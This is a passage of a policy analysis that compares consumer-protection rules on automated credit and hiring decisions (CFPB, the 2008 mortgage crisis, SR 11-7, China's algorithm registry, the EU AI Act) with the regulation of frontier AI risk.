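On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. His executive order could not repeal the job discrimination statute, which Congress amended in 1991 to include the disparate-impact test, so private lawsuits such as Mobley's continued. In its 2026 opinion against the hiring guidelines, the Justice Department went further and questioned the constitutional basis of the rules.

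The credit statute was more exposed because it doesn't mention the test, so applicants had relied on the CFPB's rules and the statute's history. The CFPB's new rule, in force since July 21, 2026, states that the "effects test" does not apply. The rule still bars a lender from using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or sex, but only if the lender intends to favor or disadvantage people on that basis. The bank that refused the car loan could therefore keep using a factor that leads it to reject many more women than men, as long as it didn't choose or use the factor for that purpose.

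The CFPB's main reason for removing disparate impact from Regulation B was the wording of the credit statute. The job discrimination statute forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, a phrase that refers to results. The credit statute has no such phrase and forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" sex, race and other characteristics. In 2015, the Supreme Court said that antidiscrimination statutes cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits their purpose. According to Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the CFPB also pointed out that the court has never extended disparate-impact claims to every antidiscrimination law. The CFPB concluded that following the text mattered more than the plans people had made under the old rule.

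Critics reply that Congress intended the statute to include an effects test. The National Consumer Law Center cites a 1970s Senate report in which lawmakers expected courts to apply the *Griggs* approach to credit. It adds that Congress amended the statute several times without removing the test, and that federal agencies jointly endorsed the test in 1994. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell, but the CFPB adopted it almost unchanged.

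The CFPB has the stronger argument on the text, though its critics have the stronger one on the history. Courts will have to choose between them, because a 2024 Supreme Court ruling means they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. The Alliance's lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart.

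State rules now matter more. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that state law still covers disparate impact in credit, and Maryland strengthened its housing law in May 2026. In employment, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January, that bans AI with discriminatory effects and the use of zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups. But Colorado has repealed a legal duty to guard against discrimination by AI. Federal housing law still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, although the housing department has proposed repealing its rule on such claims.

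### Whether measuring a disparity creates legal risk

An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives claimants the evidence for the first step of a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues argue that this gives employers a strong reason not to measure the ratio. They put the maximum penalty for ignoring New York's law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. No federal rule protects an employer that publishes an audit to comply with a city law.

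Suppose publishing a bad result would raise an employer's chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit by one percentage point. Publishing would then have an expected cost of $20,000, plus the auditor's fee. If the chance of receiving the maximum fine for not publishing is 1%, the expected fine is $5,475, so the employer saves money by not publishing. The city would have to raise that chance to nearly 4% for the expected fine to exceed the expected cost of the lawsuit. These numbers are invented, but the Comptroller's findings suggest that the real chance of a fine was very small.

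Some New York employers avoided the choice by giving up the software, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Applicants gain if the tools were biased. But no law makes an employer publish the selection rates of its human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software and are harder to test.

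Acting on a measured disparity carries a different risk. In 2003, New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The city threw out the results, fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit. White firefighters and one Hispanic colleague sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, because the city had made a decision based on race without strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. An employer that finds a disparity before it uses a tool is safer than New Haven was, because nobody has yet earned a promotion that it would be taking away.

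Lawmakers have tried to reduce the legal risk of testing for bias. Since 1996, lenders have had a privilege that keeps the results of some voluntary tests out of court if the lender corrects the problems it finds. The privilege doesn't cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how a bank would normally calculate an impact ratio. Connecticut took a milder approach in a hiring-software law that takes effect in October 2027. The law doesn't require audits, but if someone sues an employer, the court may consider the employer's efforts to test for bias. This gives employers a reason to test and doesn't keep the results secret, although they can't know in advance how much credit a judge will give them.

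The evidence for a chilling effect is mostly indirect. Researchers have shown that employers had a motive to avoid measurement and that few published audits, but confusion about the definition and the lack of enforcement could explain much of the failure to publish. Nobody seems to have compared similar employers with and without legal protection for their audits, which would be a good test. The federal withdrawal will not provide a clean test either, because it makes a bad result less risky for a lender to discover but also removes much of the reason to look for one.

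Developers of frontier models could face the same problem, since a test showing that a model can help make a weapon may later be used to prove that the developer knew it could. Requiring the test would remove the option of skipping it, but only if the developer can't decide whether the requirement applies.

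## Consumer credit law and the 2008 financial crisis

Credit offers a historical test of whether safeguards for individuals prepare a government for a larger disaster. By 2008, Americans had been able to dispute errors in their credit files for almost 40 years. For more than 30 years, lenders had been required to treat applicants equally and give reasons for refusing them. The crisis that began in US mortgage lending still caught regulators unprepared. By early 2011, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the government panel that investigated the causes.

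One likely reason is that notices and disputes mainly help people whom lenders refuse, while the crisis grew out of loans that lenders approved. A borrower whose broker had exaggerated her income got the mortgage, so she received no adverse action notice and had little reason to check her credit file. The Commission didn't discuss these rights in its conclusions, so this explanation is inferred from how the rights work.

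### Loans that fail together

Eight years before the crisis, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) distinguished two aims of bank supervision. The micro-prudential aim is to keep each bank from failing, and the macro-prudential aim is to limit the damage to the economy when a large part of the financial system fails at once.

Suppose a bank makes 100 mortgages whose payments start low and jump after two years. Few of the borrowers could afford the higher payments, but they can refinance as long as house prices keep rising. In 19 years out of 20, prices rise and 4% of the loans default. In the other year, prices fall and 44% default. The average risk per loan is

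0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 44% = 6%.

The bank can survive up to 20 defaults. An examiner who assumed that each of the 100 loans had an independent 6% chance of default would put the chance of more than 20 defaults at less than one in a million. The true chance is about one in 20, because a fall in house prices makes all the loans more likely to default at once. Other banks with similar loans would fail in the same year, and their sales of repossessed houses would push prices down further.

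Wall Street firms spread this error by turning mortgages into securities. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate the method with two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. A firm pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool. The junior claim absorbs the first loss, so the senior claim fails only if both bonds default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent and 10% if the bonds always default together. Firms then pooled claims from many such deals and divided them again, which magnified any mistake about how closely the defaults were linked. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 top-rated claims on these repackaged pools in 2007, and rating agencies later cut 27 of them to "junk".

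Crockett, who ran the Bank for International Settlements, suspected that supervisors focused on individual banks largely because they had a duty to protect depositors. He argued that they could use many of the same tools to protect the whole system. For instance, a supervisor can make a bank hold more capital if its failure would do more damage. Tools for supervising individual banks can therefore help protect the system, but only if someone sets the requirements with the whole system in mind. The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit are harder to use this way, because they describe only one applicant.

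### Powers that the Federal Reserve left unused

Consumer law gave regulators a more useful power. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 restricted a narrow class of expensive mortgages, partly by barring lenders from ignoring whether the borrower could repay. It also required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to prohibit unfair or deceptive practices in mortgage lending more broadly. The Fed's rules could bind every kind of mortgage lender, including companies that no bank regulator examined.

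After hearings in 2000, the Fed's staff proposed extending the repayment rule to all mortgages. Fed officials rejected the idea, according to *Credit Expansion*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. The Fed's general counsel told the Commission that officials had feared a broad rule would stop legitimate loans and a detailed one would be easy to evade.

The Fed made a smaller change in 2001, which lenders evaded. Its economists had expected the revised rules to cover up to 38% of subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. The rules covered about 1%, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report, *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010). The report attributes the gap partly to lenders changing their terms to stay under the thresholds. In July 2008, a year after the subprime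 market had shut down, the Fed required lenders to consider borrowers' ability to repay on nearly all subprime mortgages.

Many states passed their own laws against predatory lending. Two federal bank regulators preempted these laws, meaning federal rules overrode them for the banks those regulators supervised.

The Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and called the Fed's failure to set mortgage standards the "prime example" of ignored warnings. Sheila Bair, who led the federal deposit insurer during the crisis, told the Commission that a rule requiring documented income might have prevented it. That may be too optimistic, because the Commission also blamed investment banks with very little capital, unregulated derivatives and careless rating agencies, and such a rule would not have fixed those.

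The finding is also politically contested. Courthouse News reports that the six members behind the majority opinion were all Democratic appointees. The other four dissented. Three argued that the majority put too much weight on American regulation, since countries with different rules had housing bubbles and bank failures too. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government policies to expand home ownership.

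The majority had examined one such policy, the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which pushes banks to lend in neighborhoods they used to avoid. It found that loans covered by the act were half as likely to default as similar loans from independent lenders in the same neighborhoods. This is fairly good evidence that a rule meant to widen access to credit did not cause the crisis, though it doesn't show that such rules made the system safer.

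### What complaints and lending data revealed

Borrowers' complaints gave an early warning of bad loans. Consumer groups told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that they had repeatedly contacted Congress and the bank regulators about abusive lending. In 2000, a government task force held hearings in five cities and heard about forged signatures, invented incomes and lenders who kept refinancing the same loan to collect fees.

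The Fed had little chance to learn from such complaints because in January 1998 it formally adopted a policy of not investigating consumer complaints about the nonbank subsidiaries of bank holding companies. These subsidiaries made a significant share of subprime mortgages. In 2004, Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported that bank regulators saw little evidence of predatory lending at the institutions they supervised, and that the nonbank subsidiaries got less federal supervision.

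Patricia McCoy, a law professor who served on the Fed's Consumer Advisory Council, said that when individual complaints did reach the Fed, it dismissed them unless someone could prove a broad problem with "systemic consequences". Margot Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center recalled asking at a Fed meeting, "How many anecdotes makes it real?" If McCoy is right, officials ignored individual cases because no one had proved a systemic risk, even though those cases were early signs of one. This is the reverse of the usual claim that attention to individual cases diverts attention from systemic risk.

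In 2002 the Fed decided that lenders should report the prices of their more expensive mortgages, but the public didn't see the figures until 2005. The data helped researchers compare what different groups paid. They were much less useful for predicting defaults because they didn't include credit scores or show whether anyone had checked a borrower's income.

Neither source could have revealed the full danger. The Commission found that senior officials knew of a debate about a housing bubble but didn't see that its collapse could threaten the whole financial system. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what risks Lehman's derivatives contracts created for others. A homeowner with an unaffordable mortgage could have told regulators about her broker but not about those contracts.

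### Two new bodies and a rule that serves both

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which split the work between two new bodies. The CFPB took over most federal consumer-finance rules, including those on credit notices. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, chaired by the Treasury secretary, watches for risks to the whole financial system and can place a large nonbank company under the Fed's supervision. The CFPB's director has a vote on the council. The council can set aside a CFPB rule by a two-thirds vote if the rule would endanger the banking system or financial stability.

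Congress assigned the job of watching for systemic risk to a separate body with different members and powers, rather than to a consumer agency. The Act's design suggests that Congress saw this as a different job from consumer protection, and that splitting the work meant consumer protection no longer depended on a central bank with other priorities.

Dodd-Frank's ability-to-repay rule protects both individual borrowers and the financial system. The rule took effect in January 2014 and requires mortgage lenders to rely on documented and verified information, as Hoskins explained to Congress in *The Ability-to-Repay Rule* (2014). Suppose a borrower earns $5,000 a month and her monthly payment will start at $1,200 and later rise to $2,000. Before the rule, a broker could record her income as $7,000 and point to the first payment, which is 17% of that. Now the lender must verify the $5,000 and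 consider the $2,000 payment, which is 40% of her income.

The ability-to-repay rule protects a borrower from losing her home. It also reduces the number of borrowers who would default in the same year because they could no longer refinance. *Why the Ability to Repay Rule Is Vital to Financial Stability* (2020) argues this at length, drawing on research into defaults and earlier state lending laws. The ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB Issues Analyses of Qualified Mortgage Rule* (2019) reports that the CFPB's own assessment found negligible effects on borrowers' access to credit. The rule's benefits are harder to measure, because lenders had already tightened their standards after the crash.

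This is the best example in credit of what Tokson and colleagues predict, since lawmakers extended a 1994 consumer rule until it also limited a systemic risk. That reading is an inference from the sequence of laws. However, the rule is a precaution that a lender must take before making a loan, so it has little in common with explanation, contestation or a test for disparate impact. Lawmakers also extended it only after the crisis, although the Fed's staff had proposed much the same thing years before.

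### Bank guidance on model risk

The Commission also found that banks and rating agencies had too often let mathematical models replace judgment. In April 2011, the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this problem, known to bankers by the Fed's reference number, SR 11-7. The guidance defined model risk as the harm that can result from relying on a wrong model or using a model for the wrong purpose.

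For the bank that refused the car loan, the guidance would have worked in roughly this way:

- The bank keeps an inventory of its models, and the entry for the scoring model records its purpose, its limits and who is responsible for it.
- People who didn't build the model and don't profit from its use validate it. They check its assumptions and data and compare its predictions with results.
- The bank keeps monitoring the model in use. If it predicted that 5% of borrowers would default and 8% do, someone has to find out why and perhaps restrict or replace the model.

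Regulators withdrew SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The replacement, described in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps validation and monitoring but is weaker. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners won't criticize a bank for not following it. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators said they would ask the public for information about banks' use of such systems. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models.

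No prominent proposal seems to apply SR 11-7 by name to frontier models, but some proposals recommend similar practices. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) observes that developers did not seem to have anyone responsible for checking whether their risk management worked. It favors a structure common in banks, in which the staff who run a business manage its risks, a separate team oversees those staff, and internal auditors check both. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) borrows more widely from safety-critical industries.

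Some parts of SR 11-7 would probably transfer better than others. An inventory would be useful to a developer that runs unreleased models internally, and independent validators could check its safety tests. But a developer couldn't compare a predicted risk of catastrophe with results, as a bank can with car loans. This is an inference, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, also concludes that existing approaches to risk assessment have limited use for frontier AI. It names five research traditions that the field should combine, including safety engineering and cybersecurity but not consumer protection.

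### Limits of the comparison

The comparison between mortgages and AI is also an inference, and it rests on one crisis in one country. Nobody can test how the 2000s would have gone if the Fed had used its powers, or if there had been no consumer credit law. The episode is therefore good evidence that a country can have these rights for decades and still suffer a systemic crisis, but weak evidence about whether the rights made the crisis less likely or less severe.

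Mortgage lending changed slowly enough that a requirement to document income would have made as much sense in 1994 as in 2006, but a rule written for today's frontier AI models may not fit the next generation. Mortgage lending also harmed borrowers long before the financial system failed, which gave regulators about a decade of complaints to act on. A terrorist's attempt to make a pathogen with an AI system might produce no complaints, so AI regulators would have to rely more on tests and incident reports.

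The country was also able to recover from the 2008 crisis. The government rescued several large financial companies, and Congress had time to write the repayment rule into law for later borrowers. Congress would not have that chance after a catastrophe that ended human control of AI. A smaller AI disaster might still leave time to extend an existing law, as Congress did with mortgages, but only if the law covered the right companies and somebody was willing to use it.

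## Rules on automated decisions that came first in China and the European Union

In US mortgage lending, lawmakers extended a consumer rule to a systemic risk only after a crisis. China and the European Union both began regulating narrower AI systems before they wrote rules for general-purpose models, and neither waited for a disaster. In both places, the later rules build on the earlier ones. Whether this is evidence that safeguards for individual decisions help govern catastrophic AI risk depends on which parts of the earlier rules lawmakers reused, and whether those parts came from such safeguards.

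### Two Chinese laws on automated decisions

China's privacy law gives people rights much like those in the GDPR's Article 22. Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires companies that make automated decisions with personal data to keep the process transparent and the results fair, and forbids them to charge people unreasonably different prices. People can ask a company to clarify a decision that could significantly affect them, and can refuse to let software decide alone.

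The law's definition of automated decision-making includes programs that assess a person's credit status, according to China Justice Observer. If a bank's software rejected a car loan application, the applicant could therefore ask for an explanation and insist that a person take part in the decision. But Article 24 sets no deadline for the explanation and doesn't specify how detailed it must be.

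A second set of rules took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, from news feeds to the software that assigns orders to food-delivery riders. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translate the main duties in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. Users can switch off personalized recommendations and delete the tags that companies have attached to them. A company whose algorithm has a major influence on users' rights must give an explanation, and it must run a complaints system and report back on the results. A company that ignores an order to fix a violation of these duties, or commits a serious violation, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000).

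The draft of China's 2022 rules would have barred companies from using "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version dropped that ban. It kept a ban on unreasonable price differences between consumers and a duty to protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by algorithms.

The worker protections in China's rules followed a 2020 magazine exposé about delivery riders who ran red lights because the software gave them too little time (Sheehan, 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the public outcry led to the protections. An engineering manager at one delivery platform said that changing the algorithm became a top priority, and the delivery company Meituan reported that its software now makes four time estimates and uses the longest. Sheehan did not measure whether riders benefited, and anecdotes suggest that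 their work is still grueling.

### A registry for algorithms that influence the public

Regulators reused the algorithm registry more than any other part of the 2022 rules. A company must register an algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch if the algorithm has "public opinion properties" or could mobilize people. The CAC asks which datasets the company trained the algorithm on, whether the data include biometric features, and what the company found when it assessed the algorithm's security. The public sees only a short, nontechnical summary.

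This duty depends on an algorithm's influence on the public rather than the harm it might do to one person. A bank that scores loan applicants with its own software would probably not have to file, although food-delivery companies did. Sheehan traces the rules to 2017, when the Communist Party became alarmed that algorithms in news apps from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, chose stories without regard to the party's priorities. Officials later added protections for users and workers. The registry and the right to an explanation therefore serve different purposes, although they are part of the same regulation.

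One detail hints at a link to individual decisions. An expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's public directory of algorithms used by city agencies, which included a model for assessing teachers. Sheehan considers the directory a possible inspiration for the registry. But a Chinese law professor had already proposed a registry in 2016, after a student died following bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The CAC had also set up a registry for blockchain services in 2019.

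### Sheehan's argument about reusable tools

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) gives the best-known argument that China's early rules made later ones easier. Sheehan calls the registry "regulatory scaffolding" because ministries can include it in each new regulation and change the filing requirements. He also argues that officials build up know-how. When CAC staff first met AI companies to discuss their filings, they reportedly understood so little of the technology that the companies had to explain it with metaphors. Sheehan thinks such meetings are awkward but probably necessary, because officials learn what they don't know and whom to hire.

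The sequence of rules fits this argument. In November 2022, regulators finished rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, audio and video) that required companies to use the same registry. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The CAC decided the new rules were inadequate, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final version in July. That version also requires a filing under the 2022 rules, as do the later rules on labeling AI content, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners.

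Sheehan also doubted that the CAC would keep its leading role once regulation reached areas such as frontier research, because its main expertise is in controlling online content. He expected the early rules to lead to a national AI law. Three years later, experts were still drafting proposals for one, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

### A second filing for generative AI

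The way regulators used the registry gives the argument less support. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, drew on official documents and on interviews from April to June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The lawyers described two parallel filings. The original one had remained largely a formality, and regulators had added a much stricter one for generative AI services available to the public.

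In the stricter process, a company gives provincial officials accounts to test the model before its release. If the officials dislike its answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The company also hands over its self-assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its own test questions. Some lawyers said that the CAC used outside firms to do the testing.

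None of this appears in the 2023 rules, which only refer companies to a security assessment and the existing registry. Regulators had built a second process beside the existing one, but someone reading only the legal text would conclude that China had applied an old tool to a new problem. This difference between the rules and the practice may also explain why two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagreed. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies merely had to register, while Sheehan thought that regulators were treating registration like a license.

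The stricter process seems to have an older source than the registry. The CAC's April 2023 draft referred to a 2018 security assessment for new internet technologies, and some lawyers first called the new filing "security assessment 2.0". The phrase about public opinion and social mobilization also appears in a 2018 CAC document. The regulator was extending a system of content control that existed before it wrote any rules on recommendation algorithms.

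The officials' know-how is harder to trace. Sheehan infers from the published drafts that one CAC bureau wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, and another wrote the draft on generative AI. CAC bureaus comment on each other's drafts, so lessons could have spread between them. But nobody has compared these officials with a new team that started in 2023, and they may have learned less from two years of meetings about news feeds than they would have from a few months of testing chatbots.

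Bit Wise's evidence is also limited because the lawyers sometimes contradicted each other and the procedures kept changing. Filings have grown a lot since then. The CAC had approved 190 models by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 services by the end of 2025, and AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* puts it at 988 by June 30, 2026. These totals don't show how strict the tests are, because the CAC doesn't publish failures and a company can keep trying until it passes.

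### Whether China's filing covers catastrophic risk

All the insiders interviewed for Bit Wise agreed that the tests focus on content. According to Sheehan, a draft standard from October 2023 required that less than 4% of each training dataset be objectionable and that more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive questions be acceptable. A model that gave 99 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions would pass. That error rate may be tolerable for answers about politics, but one correct answer on how to make a pathogen could be enough for a disaster. Regulators could reuse the test accounts to check for such answers, but they would need a different pass mark.

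The later version of the standard is broader. It names more than 30 risks, including algorithmic bias and wrong answers about China's political system, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center that translated it. ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* adds that companies must submit a safety assessment when they file and should pay close attention to long-term risks.

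Chinese officials have since written much more about catastrophic risk, mostly in guidance. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), version 2.0 of China's AI safety framework warns that terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework also recommends keeping sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets and discusses loss of human control. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks, and that a standards committee had issued version 3.0 of the framework.

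Binding law has changed less. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements. Opinion within the state also seems divided. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that judged loss of control unlikely in the near term and so ranked it as a medium-to-low priority.

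Some of the work on dangerous models is happening outside the CAC, as Sheehan's doubts about the agency would suggest. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 Chinese models in 2025 and rated two high-risk and nine medium-risk. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched a network that describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

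The CAC doesn't publish its test questions, so some may already be about weapons. But no published rule seems to require a test for catastrophic risk as a condition of filing. The filing requirement also applies only to services for the public, so a developer that runs a powerful model just for its own research doesn't have to file, even though the model could escape its test environment during that research.

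In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng predicted that regulators could turn the registry and the self-assessments toward frontier risks if they became concerned about them, and they now appear to be. If the CAC added weapons or loss-of-control tests to the existing filing, that would confirm her prediction and be much better evidence for Sheehan's argument. The CAC would still be reusing content control, since nothing in the filing depends on a borrower's right to an explanation.

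China would probably have built a similar filing system for generative AI even without the 2022 rules. The CAC already had the 2018 assessment and experience with other registries, and ChatGPT gave it a strong reason to act. The 2022 rules may have saved it some months by providing a filing website, a legal text to cite and contacts at the main companies. The generative AI filing would probably be the same without the privacy law's right to clarification.

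### The EU's AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft centered on a list of "high-risk" uses, including screening job applicants and rating people's creditworthiness. Companies that built software for these uses would have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The draft had no chapter on general-purpose models and gave rejected applicants no right to an explanation.

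Both gaps closed during the negotiations. National governments added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022. In June 2023, the European Parliament's amendments proposed both a right to an explanation and duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for large general models. Negotiators agreed on the whole law in December 2023. The AI Act's right to an explanation is therefore no older than its rules for general models, and the precautions for builders of high-risk tools came before both.

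The chapter on general-purpose models requires every developer to document its models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by red teaming, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An official code of practice from 2025 names four risks that developers must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Unlike China's filing, the EU's rules clearly cover catastrophic risk.

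| Point of comparison | Hiring and credit tools | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2021 draft | Yes | No |
| Who must comply | The tool's builder, and the employer or bank that uses it | The model's developer |
| Main duties | Risk management, checks for biased data, records, human oversight | Red teaming, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, security |
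| Detailed guidance | Technical standards | Code of practice |
| Enforcer | Mainly national authorities | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Start of duties | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |

Both sets of duties require companies to look for risks, reduce them and keep records. But those ideas are common in EU product safety law, which is much older than the AI Act. For example, when the AI Office supervises an AI system, it has the general powers of a market surveillance authority, which come partly from a 2019 regulation on product checks, according to the Council of the EU (2026). Drafters could have taken the same ideas from rules on machinery or toys.

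### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about her. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that made the decision then has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with its latest changes.

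Unlike GDPR Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that people make with AI advice. If a loan officer in Madrid reads a score from the bank's software, looks through the application and refuses a car loan, the applicant could ask how much the score mattered and what else counted against her.

Article 86 entitles her to an explanation, but not to a new decision or a second reviewer, so she can't use it to contest the outcome. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right to an explanation. The bank has to explain its decision only if she asks, though another article of the Act requires organizations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them.

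### Why the duties for hiring and credit came later

The duties for hiring and credit tools were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. Under the original text of Article 113, reproduced on the page *EU AI Act*, the chapter on general-purpose models was to apply a year earlier, except for the article on fines. The Commission could therefore fine the developers of these models only from August 2026. Developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

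In July 2026, the EU widened the gap between the two sets of rules by adopting an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal published it on July 24, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment delayed the duties for hiring and credit tools until December 2, 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models and everything else that already applied stayed in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

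Some applicants will have to wait much longer than 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a tool on the market before the new date has to meet the requirements only if its design changes substantially. The Council's text adds that a company may keep selling copies of the unchanged tool. A bank could buy scoring software in 2028 that another bank first used in 2026, and neither would have to comply as long as the design stayed the same. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

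The amendment did not change Article 86 or its start date of August 2, 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right to an explanation formally exists but probably can't help anyone yet. Read literally, the exemption for older tools would also exclude many applicants after December 2027, and they would have to rely on the GDPR.

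The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national governments that were slow to set up their authorities. The rules for general-purpose models depended less on standards and national authorities, because developers could follow a code of practice and the Commission was the only enforcer. Setting up one office to oversee a handful of large developers is quicker than setting up authorities in 27 countries to oversee thousands of employers and banks.

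### What the reversed order shows

The EU's rules for frontier models came into force before anyone had to follow the AI Act's rules on hiring and credit. Frontier rules therefore don't require a working system of safeguards for individual decisions to be in place first. The AI Office can't have learned from enforcing the hiring and credit rules, though some of its staff may have brought experience from the GDPR or other fields.

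Lessons may now pass from the rules on general-purpose models to the rules on individual decisions instead. The amending regulation suggests that experience with the parts already in force can inform the parts still to come. It also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. If a frontier developer sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the office would normally supervise the developer's compliance, while national authorities would still supervise the employers that used it. An institution set up largely for general-purpose models would gain powers over individual decisions, which is the reverse of what advocates of early safeguards predict.

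One legal rule did spread from high-risk tools to other AI, as they expect. The Act originally let only the builders of high-risk tools process sensitive data, such as race or health, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to the builders and users of other AI systems and models. This could help auditors get the kind of data that was missing from New York's bias audits. But the amendment doesn't require anyone to process this data, and it addresses bias in general models, not catastrophic risk.

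The earlier work could still have been useful despite the order of the dates, because drafting and enforcement are different stages. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the EU already had a bill before Parliament, with definitions and a system of fines, and it had negotiators who knew the subject. Lawmakers could therefore add a chapter instead of starting a new law. Tokson and colleagues predict that lawmakers can extend rules on immediate harms, and the EU did something similar with an unfinished bill.

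The dates also don't prove that effort was diverted from present harms. The standards bodies and national governments that fell behind were not writing the code of practice for general models, so moving staff from one task to the other would not have solved the main problem. The same amendment also banned, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers would probably not have added those bans if they had lost interest in present harms.

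Without the 2021 draft, the EU would probably still have regulated general-purpose models, but perhaps later. The Act took about 38 months from proposal to adoption in June 2024. If the Commission had proposed a separate law in April 2023, the same pace would have led to adoption around June 2026, two years after the Act. The 2026 amendment took less than eight months, and at that speed a separate law would have been adopted by the end of 2023. The slower pace is more realistic because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in late 2023. They may have accepted the Act's chapter on general-purpose models partly because they wanted the rest of the Act.

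The open bill may therefore have saved as much as two years, which matters when models improve every few months. Not all of that saving can be credited to the safeguards for job and loan applicants. The 2021 draft also covered facial recognition, power grids and medical devices, and a bill on those subjects alone could have included the chapter on general models just as well.

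## Discrimination and frontier AI laws in the United States

American states have passed separate laws on individual automated decisions and on frontier models, whereas the EU put its rules on both into one law. The separation makes it easier to see whether one kind of law helped or hindered the other. In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI, but it replaced the law before anyone had to comply.

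### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

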